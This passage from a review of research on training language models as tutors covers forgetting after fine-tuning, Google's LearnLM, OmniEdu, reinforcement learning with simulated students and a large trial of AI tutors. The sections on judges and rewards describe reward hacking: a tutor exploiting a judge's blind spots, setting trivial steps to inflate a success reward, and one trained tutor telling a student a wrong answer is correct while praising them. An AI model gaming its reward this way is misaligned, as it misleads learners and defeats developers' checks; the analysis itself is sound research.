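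A model uses the same parameters for teaching, solving equations and everything else. If the loss counts only tutoring replies, training can weaken other skills without any penalty. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues measured it by training the same small model, ChatGLM3-6B, in several ways and testing it on two sets of school word problems:

| Version | GSM8K problems solved | MAWPS problems solved | Teaching score |
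|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.4% | 79.8% | 0.11 |
| Tutoring dialogues only | 31.2% | 70.1% | 0.58 |
| Dialogues and problems mixed together | 15.9% | 64.6% | 0.54 |
| Dialogues first, then problems | 60.6% | 81.4% | 0.62 |

Training on tutoring dialogues alone halved the GSM8K score. A short second stage of training on ordinary problems recovered almost all of the loss, and the teaching score also rose slightly. The second stage needed only about one problem for every ten dialogues.

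This suggests the damage is avoidable, but the recovery may be limited to the kinds of problems tested. The second stage used problems from the same two collections as the tests, so the scores don't show whether other abilities recovered. The version of SocraticLM in *MathTutorBench*, which was built on a stronger mathematics model, also lost problem-solving ability. So did the small Qwen model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained on example conversations.

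A frequently cited report of broader damage is easy to misread. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, trained two open models, Vicuna 7B and 13B, on 648 conversations about college biology. Adak and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that training on student–tutor dialogue harms a model's factual accuracy and reasoning. But the models that got worse had learned to write the student's side of the conversation, including the misconceptions. As a control, Sonkar and colleagues trained other copies on the tutor's side of the same data:

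| Average over seven benchmarks | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Trained to write the tutor's replies | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| Trained to write the student's replies | 55.4 | 58.2 |

On a test of truthfulness, the 7B student model fell from 50% to 37%, while the tutor model rose to 52%. The tutor models did worse, however, when they had to write short answers to the same kind of question. Still, the experiment mainly shows the risk of training a model to imitate students. A developer who wants a tutor can use the student's messages as context and compute the loss only on the tutor's replies.

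Sonkar and colleagues also put special markers around the student's replies to mark when the model should imitate a misconception. This recovered about half of what the 7B model had lost and a third of what the 13B model had lost. As with SocraticLM's separate instructions, the model does better when the text includes a cue for which behaviour to produce.

### Google's LearnLM

Google first built a separate tutoring model, then added teaching data to the training of its main model. The tutoring model, LearnLM-Tutor, was released in May 2024 and was a version of Gemini 1.0 fine-tuned only on examples. On most of the teaching qualities they rated, educators preferred it to Gemini 1.0 given tutoring instructions.

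LearnLM-Tutor seems to have kept its general abilities. Jurenka and colleagues report that it matched Gemini Pro on standard tests, with 72% on MMLU (broad knowledge) and 33% on MATH (competition problems). They note that such tests can miss damage, because the question format may trigger behaviour from pre-training that the model no longer shows in a lesson. They therefore had people check the factual claims in tutoring conversations. These checkers fully verified 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's factual replies and 96% of Gemini's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

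Improvements in general capability soon reduced the advantage of specialised training. An earlier version of the tutor had far outperformed PaLM 2, the model it was built on. When the team applied nearly the same training to Gemini 1.0, the resulting tutor had a much smaller lead over Gemini 1.0 prompted with tutoring instructions. This at least partly fits the by-product hypothesis, because the newer model knew more and followed instructions better before the team trained it to teach.

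Google changed its approach in December 2024. *LearnLM* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024) reports that schools and companies wanted different and sometimes contradictory behaviour from a tutor, and that fine-tuning again for each application was impractical while the underlying models improved so quickly. The team therefore trained the model to follow instructions about how to teach, which it called pedagogical instruction following. Every training conversation began with an instruction describing the teaching it contained, such as a rule against revealing the answer. The instructions had to be specific because a model learns to ignore vague ones that don't help it predict the reply.

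The team also mixed its data into every stage of Gemini's own post-training instead of tuning a finished model afterwards. In simplified form, the training then minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \lambda L_{\text{teaching}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{general}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the teaching data. A change that improves tutoring but damages general skills now raises the second term, which pushes training away from it.

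Teaching experts compared the result, LearnLM, with three leading models of the time. On average, they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures measure how strongly the experts leaned towards LearnLM on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons it won. All the models received the same teaching instructions, so the 13% preference over the original Gemini is the best estimate of what the extra training added beyond those instructions.

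Examples don't account for all of that gain, because the new recipe also rewarded replies that people preferred, which Modi and colleagues found considerably more effective. The educators who played the learners, however, had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some liked that LearnLM made them work for the answer, but one complained that it withheld the answer even when the student clearly needed it.

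Modi and colleagues argue that mixing the data lets a model learn to teach without losing its ability to reason, read images or state facts correctly, but their main text gives no before-and-after benchmark scores to support this. LearnLM's top problem-solving score in *MathTutorBench* provides some independent support.

Google added some of the teaching data to Gemini 2.0. *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* reports that Google built LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Educators preferred that model in Google's arena. Google Cloud still describes LearnLM as part of Gemini 2.5, which is no longer Google's latest model. In January, Gomes (2026) announced in *Collaborating with Khan Academy to build the best AI tools for learners* that new learning tools for Khan Academy use Gemini models.

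Merging the data probably helped students, because anyone who used Gemini could benefit. But it also left outsiders less able to judge whether teaching ability can be separated from general capability, because only Google could train a recent Gemini without the teaching data and compare it with the original.

### What OmniEdu improved

OmniEdu is much easier to examine, because Liang and colleagues published the models, the training data and detailed results. The September 2026 release has three models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each built from a Qwen model. The training set contains 69,999 examples:

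| Kind of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and explaining school problems | 31,855 | 45.5% |
| Choosing and giving help | 14,226 | 20.3% |
| Placing problems in the curriculum | 9,381 | 13.4% |
| Diagnosing errors and gaps in knowledge | 5,489 | 7.8% |
| General instructions | 9,048 | 12.9% |

The general examples are longer than the others and provide about a quarter of the text the model learns to write. The models went through the whole set three times, with the following results:

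| Test | 4B before → after | 9B before → after | 27B before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench scaffolding | 20.4% → 75.8% | 14.0% → 75.3% | 57.2% → 78.7% |
| TutorBench | 45.5% → 46.7% | 45.4% → 48.2% | 58.6% → 59.4% |
| LongTutor teaching (out of 5) | 1.60 → 2.29 | 1.48 → 2.66 | 2.74 → 3.02 |
| GAOKAO-Bench (school exams) | 89.0% → 90.5% | 92.9% → 93.7% | 91.6% → 94.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 58.1% → 60.6% | 62.1% → 63.6% | 74.2% → 77.8% |
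| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 50.5% → 52.6% | 58.4% → 60.8% | 65.0% → 68.0% |

Every score rose, which is very different from what happened to ChatGLM3-6B. The GPQA gains are too small to show that the models became better at science. With $n$ questions and a success rate of $p$, the standard error of the difference between two models is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

if their errors are independent. For 198 questions and a success rate of 75%, this is 4.4 percentage points, more than any of the three gains. But separability in training only requires that general ability stay about the same, and the scores support that well.

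Scores on the separate *TutorBench* tasks help explain why training improved scaffolding a lot but the overall *TutorBench* score very little. After training, the 27B model scored 6.7 points higher at giving hints in conversations without pictures and 4.7 points higher in those with pictures. It scored 4.0 and 4.5 points lower, respectively, at explaining. Training seems to have moved the model from telling students things towards asking them questions, which *MathTutorBench* rewards but *TutorBench* rewards only in some tasks. The tuned model may be slightly worse for a student who needs an explanation.

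Instructions alone could have produced much of this change, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the scaffolding scores with and without the same tutoring instructions:

| Model | Untuned, plain instructions | Untuned, tutoring instructions | Tuned, plain instructions | Tuned, tutoring instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 20% | 37% | 76% | 77% |
| 9B | 14% | 55% | 75% | 78% |
| 27B | 57% | 75% | 79% | 80% |

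Training raised the 27B model's score by 22 points without tutoring instructions but by only 5 points with them. The smallest model still gained 39 points with the instructions. Training therefore seems to help most when a model can't follow teaching instructions well, while it mainly gets a stronger model to tutor well without being told to.

### What OmniEdu leaves open

The results show that training on a broad education mixture can improve tutoring without an obvious loss elsewhere. But Liang and colleagues compared each tuned model only with its starting point, so we can't tell whether the teaching examples caused the improvement or whether those examples would be harmless if used alone.

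School problems make up nearly half of the mixture, including thousands of science questions, many with diagrams. Training on them could have raised scores on GPQA and MMMU-Pro and hidden a loss caused by the tutoring dialogues. This is plausible because SocraticLM's problem-solving ability collapsed or recovered depending on what its developers trained it on besides dialogues.

The 4B and 9B models started from base versions, which had not been through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to respond to requests, so almost any sensible set of instructions and answers might have improved them. Before training, the 9B model scored 6% on finding evidence in a student's history, compared with 26% for the 4B model. The 9B model had probably failed to answer in the required form, since a larger model from the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at reading.

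The 27B model did not start from a base version, so it is a better test, but its starting scores also look odd. On the English part of the Chinese school exam, it got 63% before training and 86% after, while the untuned 4B model got 85%. The larger model probably didn't know less English than the smaller one, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to present answers in a way the scorer accepts.

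The training data may also resemble the tests too closely. Three training sets with "TutorBench" or "MathTutor" in their names supply 8,560 of the 14,226 examples of giving help, or 60%. Sets named after LongTutor supply 70% of the examples of diagnosis. Liang and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with their final tests, so the models probably weren't trained on the exact questions. They may still have learned the tests' format and the style that the scorers prefer. However, *TutorBench* scores hardly changed, even though the set named after it was the largest of these.

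### An experiment that would isolate the teaching data

Matched training runs could answer most of these objections. Researchers would take one model that has already been through ordinary post-training, make several copies and train each on the same amount of text with the same settings. The copies would differ only in whether the mixture included school problems and whether it included teaching data. General instructions would fill any remaining space:

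| | No teaching data | Teaching data |
|---|---|---|
| No school problems | Run A | Run B |
| School problems | Run C | Run D |

Comparing D with C would show what the teaching data adds to a mixture like OmniEdu's, and comparing B with A would show what it does without school problems to protect other abilities. If general scores fell from A to B but not from C to D, developers could teach a model to tutor without lowering its general scores, but only by including suitable data alongside the teaching examples. If C tutored as well as D, the teaching examples would have added nothing beyond what practice at solving problems provided, which would favour the by-product hypothesis.

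Teaching data might even improve problem-solving. Liu and colleagues suggest that SocraticLM slightly outperformed its starting model on MAWPS because answering many students' questions about one problem may have taught it more about each step. But SocraticLM had also practised on MAWPS problems, which could also explain the gain. Comparing D with C would avoid that ambiguity.

A further run could use the same student conversations as D but replace each tutor's reply with a correct, complete explanation. If D still taught better, the benefit would have to come from how the tutor helps, not just from seeing more students' questions and mistakes. The researchers should also test the original model and every copy with and without good tutoring instructions, because training might only make a copy do by default what the original could already do when instructed.

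For the teaching tests, they would need independent conversations and scorers, and eventually human students. For general ability, they would need far more than 198 questions. The formula above gives 3,750 questions for a standard error of 1 percentage point at a success rate of 75%, or somewhat fewer if the copies tend to fail the same questions. They should also repeat each run with a different random order of examples, because two runs on identical data can differ by a point or two.

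Another university group could do this work without a frontier laboratory, starting from the training set that Liang and colleagues have released and removing the teaching examples. The set contains about 16 million tokens of replies, sorted by the ability each example is meant to teach.

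## Training by reward for teaching

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy a good tutor's words, whether or not they helped anyone. With reinforcement learning, the developer instead scores what happened afterwards. If the model is rewarded whenever its reply to the pupil who wrote 52 − 38 = 26 contains 14, it learns to say 14. If it is rewarded only when the pupil can then solve 71 − 46 alone, saying 14 does very little to earn the reward, and the model has to find a reply that changes how the pupil subtracts.

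The second reward is much harder to compute because it needs a pupil. Developers usually use a language model as the pupil, which causes most of the weaknesses of this kind of training. The approach is also still uncommon. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 15 trained or optimised a model specifically for tutoring, by any method.

### Practising on a simulated student

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter Qwen tutor on mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters played the student. Training repeats these steps:

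1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about the same problem, each up to 16 turns long. Either the student opens with an attempt or the tutor speaks first.
2. After each conversation, the student writes eight full solutions. The share that are correct is $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. A larger Qwen model judges the conversation four times, twice for giving away too much and twice for the tutor's style. If all four verdicts are favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
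4. The software combines the two into one reward for the whole conversation.
5. Training makes the tutor's words more likely if they come from the better conversations of the eight, and less likely if they come from the worse ones.

The reward in step 4 is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the price of a rejected conversation.

One of the problems concerns a student who means to press the $x^2$ key on a calculator, presses $\sqrt{x}$ by mistake and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the answer should have been 6,561. Suppose that one tutor writes out this solution, and the student then gets all eight attempts right, but the judge rejects the conversation. Another tutor asks which number has a square root of 9, the judge accepts, and the student gets four attempts right. The rewards are:

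| Weight | Tutor who tells | Tutor who asks |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 1 − 0.25 = **0.75** | 0.50 |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | **0.50** |

Telling increases the reward as long as $\lambda$ is smaller than the extra success that telling produces, which is 0.5 here. The developer takes a position on the assistance dilemma when choosing $\lambda$, as when weighting a rubric.

Step 5 uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ of its group of eight and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

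$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the tutor tells the student the solution in four of the eight conversations and asks questions in the other four. At the lower weight, telling gets +1 and asking gets −1, and at the higher weight the signs swap. But if the tutor gives the solution away in all eight, the penalty lowers every reward equally and the subtraction cancels it. The tutor can therefore learn to hold back only if it already does so in some conversations. Here it had instructions never to reveal the answer, and it followed them often enough for training to work.

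Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a strict version, in which a rejected conversation earns $-\lambda$ however well the student does afterwards.

### What the weight did to the tutor

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A model from a different family judged leakage, and the last column gives the average score from *MathTutorBench*'s trained scorer, which played no part in the training:

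| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leak the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
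| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Strict version | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Strict version with hidden planning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| Judge's verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 38.7 | 61.0% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% | −1.5 |

The large untrained models raise the solve rate most, but the simulated student may have copied solutions from them. A leaked solution can raise the student's success on a problem from 0 to 100% at most. GPT-4o leaked solutions in 35% of conversations, so leaks could account for up to 35 points, which is more than its whole gain. Leaks could also account for the whole gain from DeepSeek V3 and both untrained Qwen models. For the tutor trained at $\lambda = 1.5$, leaks can account for at most 5.4 of the 21.2 points, so at least 15.8 points must have come from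 conversations in which the judge found no leak.

That result is the table's strongest support for the view that teaching needs its own objective. A 7-billion-parameter model was far better than its untrained version at helping the student without leaking answers. It was also far better at this than LearnLM 2.0, Google's specialised tutor, which has the best teaching score and almost never leaks answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM withholds too much when a student needs direct help. The comparison favours their tutor, though, because it had trained with the same student on problems from the same collection.

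General capability still matters, because a tutor can only pass on solutions it can find. Even with no penalty for giving solutions away, the 7-billion-parameter tutor only got the student to solve about 60% of the problems. Before training, the tutor model alone could solve 66% of such problems, so giving away its solutions could not have raised the student's success rate much further.

Leakage does not fall as steadily with increasing weight as expected from the formula. The tutor trained at $\lambda = 1$ leaked 8 points more than the one at 0.75, a difference of over three times the standard error for 500 problems. Training runs probably vary a good deal, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

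### Rewarding the student's next answer

A developer can also train on pairs of replies without holding any live conversations. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies to the same student message, some from human tutors and some from models. They scored each one by

$$s = w\,y + (1-w)\,q$$

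where $y$ is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be right, and $q$ is GPT-4o's grade for the reply on a teaching rubric, scaled from 0 to 1. They set $w$ at 0.5. When two scores differed by more than 0.1, the pair went into the training set.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better reply $t^+$ relative to the worse one $t^-$. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before, it minimises

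$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(t^+)}{\pi_0(t^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t^-)}{\pi_0(t^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A low $\beta$ lets the model move further from the frozen copy. Scarlatos and colleagues needed a low value, 0.1, to raise the predicted success of the student.

In one example, Chloe buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars per half dozen, and the student forgets to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to redo the total. The trained model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, asked what 50 divided by 2 is. Both replies got 10 out of 10 on the rubric, but the predicted chance of a right answer was 59% after the first and 84% after the second. At $w = 0.5$ they would score 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a training pair, but at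 $w = 0.25$ the gap would be only 0.06, which is too small.

After training on 9,662 pairs, the small model's replies had an average predicted success of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the much larger GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric grade for style was 9.37, practically the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

The strawberry example also shows how a tutor can improve this outcome without teaching more. Almost anyone who answers "what is 50 divided by 2?" will get it right. Scarlatos and colleagues found that their model improved its score mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. They point out that these tasks usually require more than simple arithmetic and the rubric discourages questions that are too easy. Good tutors also break problems into steps for struggling students, but a reward for a correct next answer is the same whether the step was useful or trivial.

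The same predictor supplied the training signal and the final score, and it is only moderately accurate. Given one reply that led to a right answer and one that led to a wrong answer, it ranks them correctly 76% of the time. The students in the predictor's data were simulated by GPT-3.5. Two university students who judged 50 moments from the dialogues also preferred the trained model, but their rankings of which reply would lead to a right answer hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06).

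### Students who are too easy to teach

A tutor trained on a simulated student learns what works on that student. The Llama student in the Qwen experiment had instructions to collaborate with the teacher, because the teacher knew more mathematics. Like the simulated students in *EducationQ* and *TeachBench*, it could also refer to the conversation when writing its final solutions.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made the student model even easier to teach by using only problems it had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. This is sensible for training, because a student that always fails gives the tutor no signal. However, the tutor can then earn its reward by making the student more consistent at something it can already do. Li and colleagues found that this was much of what tutors achieved in *TeachBench*.

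Real students behave differently from simulated ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the language, behaviour and signs of knowledge of simulated students with those of real students in mathematics tutoring conversations. Models that were only instructed to act as students did poorly. Training on real students' messages helped a lot, but the results were still limited. The Qwen tutor and many other systems have practised on models that were only instructed to act as students.

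*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) argues that a reward for learning gain is the right objective but not sufficient, because the measure of learning determines whether the reward favours teaching or telling. The paper used one recipe, with a measure designed to favour teaching, to train tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters. The largest had the highest win rate over human teachers of all the tutors tested on MathDial conversations. The paper warns that its tutors may have overfitted to the mistakes of one frozen student, and it recommends training with a varied group. It also found that the tutors neglected encouragement and rapport, which the reward did not cover. A simulated student cannot become discouraged, so a tutor trained with one loses no reward by neglecting them.

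A more faithful simulator might solve part of the problem. *StudentSim* (2026) tests this in chess, using records of real students' wrong moves. The tutor comments on a move, a simulated student chooses again, and a chess program measures how much better the new move is. A tutor trained with a simulator fitted to student data outperformed both a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student and one with no reinforcement learning. The reward used with the fitted simulator also had two extra components based on the tutor's explanation, so the better simulation may not fully explain the advantage. The paper presents the experiment only as a proof of concept.

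None of these projects trained a tutor's replies on what real students could later do without help. The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues came closest, but its algorithm chose practice problems and did not change the chatbot's replies. One difficulty is that GRPO compares eight conversations that start from the same point, and a real student can't forget the first conversation before having the second. Researchers would have to compare similar students instead, which would require many more students.

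### Judges that can be fooled

The leakage penalty works only if the judge catches every way of handing over answers. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 30% of leaky conversations and wrongly fails 10% of good ones on each reading. If its errors were independent, a leak would get past both leakage checks 9% of the time, and at least one of four checks would reject 34% of good conversations. But one model with one set of instructions tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it more than once helps less than the 9% figure suggests. If it doesn't recognise a certain kind of leak, the tutor can use that kind every time.

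As an example of good guidance, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a conversation about the calculator problem with the tutor trained at $\lambda = 0.75$. The tutor leads the student to 81, the number originally entered, and says this is the correct answer, although the correct answer is 6,561. It adds that it is not giving the answer away, asks the student for the answer, and praises the student for working it out alone. Their example of bad teaching is a conversation in which DeepSeek V3 solves the same problem in full and the student ends with the right answer.

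The paper doesn't report the judge's verdicts on these two conversations, but neither of the judge's two sets of instructions includes checking the tutor's mathematics, so the polite and mistaken conversation could well have passed. Only $r_{\text{sol}}$ would lower its reward. If the student kept answering 81, the mistaken tutor would receive a reward of 0, while a tutor who gave away the correct solution would receive 0.25 at the same weight. The student's success is an imperfect measure of learning, but it ties the reward to whether the mathematics is correct.

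Some developers leave student learning out of the reward. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen tutor with a reward of up to five points, one for each teaching quality that a 14-billion-parameter judge model finds in the conversation, such as stimulating curiosity or adapting to the learner. The paper's reason for using a judge is that simple rules can't capture these qualities, which is fair. But a tutor can earn all five points even if the student learns nothing.

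Adding up several scores causes another problem, which *PEARL* (2026) addresses. If the grades in a group of conversations range from 0 to 1 for questioning but only from 0.9 to 1 for accuracy, which conversations count as better depends almost entirely on questioning. Training can then neglect accuracy or become unstable. *PEARL* puts the scores on comparable scales before combining them. It also penalises long conversations, because a tutor could otherwise keep asking questions long after they stop being useful.

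### Credit that arrives late

The Qwen tutor gets one reward at the end of a conversation, and training applies it equally to everything the tutor said. If the tutor asks a good question in its second turn and gives away the solution in its seventh, the judge rejects the conversation and training makes both turns less likely. Training should eventually favor the good question, but it needs many conversations to distinguish the good turns from the bad ones.

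Scoring each reply separately, as in the strawberry example, avoids the delay but makes the tutor short-sighted. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* notes that the best tutor for a single turn may be one that gives away the answer. Its method condenses the conversation into a short description of the student's state, then learns which broad teaching move helps the student most in the long run. This gives the tutor far fewer choices to learn about than assigning credit to every possible sentence would.

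Another approach estimates the value of each reply by simulating the conversation that follows. Adak and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Xin Shi and colleagues that adds a reply's effect on simulated future dialogue to the usual scores for teaching quality. In the simplest version of this approach, the software continues the conversation many times from each of two candidate replies and counts how often the simulated student succeeds. If the student succeeds in five of eight continuations after one reply and three of eight after the other, the first reply's success rate is 25 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is also about 25 points. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 200 continuations for each reply, and these are useful only if the simulated student reacts as a real one would.

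Adak and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between frequent and delayed rewards. Frequent rewards are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to exploit, while delayed rewards track student learning more closely but are noisy. Even a reward at the end of a conversation comes too early to measure lasting learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say the proper measure is a delayed test on new problems, which they leave to future work.

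### How little training it took

Each of their training runs took four GPUs about two days and cost an estimated $400. The tutor practiced in about 16,000 simulated conversations, covering roughly a fifth of its 10,000 problems, and nobody had to write or label examples of good teaching. Scarlatos and colleagues also needed only an 8-billion-parameter model and one pass through their preference pairs. Cost therefore can't be the reason ordinary models don't teach this way by default.

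The strict version was the 7-billion-parameter model whose general scores barely moved, while a copy trained on example conversations got worse at mathematics. But the strict version raised the student's solve rate barely more than the untrained model did, so it had mostly learned not to give away answers. The version with hidden planning, which can think before each reply in text the student doesn't see, is better evidence. It raised the solve rate by 20.5 points with 7% leakage, and its benchmark scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

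It is less clear that reward training is what protected those abilities. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 40 times higher for the copy trained on examples than for the reward-trained tutor. A third copy learned from pairs of better and worse conversations at an even lower rate than the tutor's. It also kept all its benchmark scores, but it leaked in 36% of conversations and its scaffolding on *MathTutorBench* did not improve. Small updates may therefore be what preserves general ability, though of the two models trained with them, only the reward-trained tutor learned to stop leaking.

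One result points the other way. On *MathTutorBench*, the tutor trained at $\lambda = 0.75$ solved 79% of the problems, down from 87% before training, and the one at 1.25 solved 83%. The tutor trained with no penalty solved 86%. A model that has learned to withhold answers may do so even when a test requires them, without having lost any mathematical ability. But in that case the larger penalty should have lowered the score more than the smaller one did. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran the general benchmarks only on the strict versions and *MathTutorBench* only on the others. Running both on the tutor trained at $\lambda = 1.5$, which gained the most of any tutor that leaked in fewer than 10% of conversations, would take far less compute than another training run.

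## Whether students learn more from stronger models

Rubrics and simulated students give only indirect evidence of how much a person would learn from a tutor. Northcutt and colleagues measured how much people learned from 13 AI tutors in a single trial. Students learned about as much from a small open model as from one that cost over 300 times more to run, but the trial could easily have missed differences that matter. Studies in schools also suggest that many students barely use an AI tutor unless someone makes them, and the quality of the model hardly matters for students who barely use it.

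### One hour with an AI tutor

In summer 2026, Northcutt and colleagues recruited 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, and offered them $50 a session. Each student took a 27-question test of GRE mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned students to spend the next hour with an AI tutor in typed chat, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. The students then took a second test without help, with new questions on the same concepts.

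The AI tutors planned the lesson from the student's mistakes, wrote practice problems and taught, but never saw the second test. Their students gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), which is between one and two extra correct answers.

The table gives the average gain for the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects, adjusted for students' first scores. The last column averages how often six teaching behaviours, such as asking the student to explain their reasoning, appeared in a tutor's conversations.

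| Tutor (reasoning setting) | Gain in points (95% interval) | Teaching behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra-high) | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (medium) | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low) | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) | 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (medium) | 14.1 (12.0 to 16.2) | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (off) | 13.6 (11.3 to 16.0) | 86% |
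| GPT-5.5 (high) | 13.5 (11.1 to 15.9) | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B (high) | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (off) | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 (medium) | 12.2 (9.8 to 14.5) | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (low) | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) | 66% |
| Human tutors | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) | 61% |
| Control group | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) | |

A joint test detected no difference among the 12 AI tutors (p = 0.755). That p-value includes a correction for running three such tests, so it is weaker evidence that the tutors were equally good than it appears. The gains and intervals in the table imply an uncorrected value of about 0.26.

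### What the trial could have missed

Individual students' gains varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 16.4 points. Each AI tutor had around 160 sessions, so the 95% margin of error for the difference between two tutors is

$$1.96 \times 16.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{160} + \frac{1}{160}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

That is over half of the 6.15 points that AI tutoring added in total. Adjusting for first scores reduces it only to about 3.3. If one tutor added 8 points and another added 5, the first would be 60% more effective, but a comparison of this size would miss the difference nearly two times out of three.

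The 12 averages have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.2. The best estimate of the real spread is therefore only about 0.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 0 to about 1.9. At 1.9, the best of 12 tutors would typically be about 6 points ahead of the worst, which is as much as AI tutoring added on average.

There is weak evidence that stronger models teach better. The three highest gains came from Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, roughly as the by-product hypothesis would predict. Their average gain was 2.5 points higher than that of the other nine tutors, but if all 12 were equally good, chance alone would put the top three about 1.9 points ahead. Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, came tenth.

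The rank correlation between cost, a crude stand-in for capability, and learning gain was 0.38. With only 12 tutors, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance. However, if the real spread is only 0.6 points, even a perfect measure of teaching ability would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with these noisy gains. The result therefore weakly supports the by-product hypothesis and does not count against it.

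An hour of tutoring with Gemma 4 31B cost $0.067 in computing, compared with $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 2.6-point difference between their students' gains is within the margin of error. Gemma also passed a test of equivalence with human tutors, but the test allowed differences of up to 4.09 points in either direction, so a tutor could lose two-thirds of the average benefit of AI tutoring and still fall within those limits.

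A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two tutors would need about 1,050 sessions per tutor. At $50 a session, paying the students would cost about $105,000. Researchers who want to know whether teaching improves with general capability would do better to spend that money comparing two models far apart in capability than to spread it over 12 models.

### Reasoning, instructions and style

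Northcutt and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of stronger and weaker settings by randomly assigning students to the same model, Opus 4.8, with reasoning either off or set to extra-high. Students gained 2.4 points more with the higher setting, give or take 3.3. Both versions typically took about 11 seconds to reply, so the higher setting may not have made the model think much longer during the conversation. Any benefit could have come from better lesson planning.

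The researchers also tried more detailed instructions, in mathematics only. These told the tutor to let students attempt a problem before giving hints, to guide them towards their own mistakes, and to ask for explanations and predictions. The average gains, with the number of sessions in brackets where the paper gives it in its comparison of instructions, point in opposite directions:

| Model | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
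|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, pilot | 15.2 (9) | 8.0 (18) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pilot | 17.8 (10) | 11.9 (10) |
| GPT-5.5, pilot | 13.6 (62) | 8.3 (26) |
| Opus 5, later groups | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, later groups | 14.7 | 19.2 |

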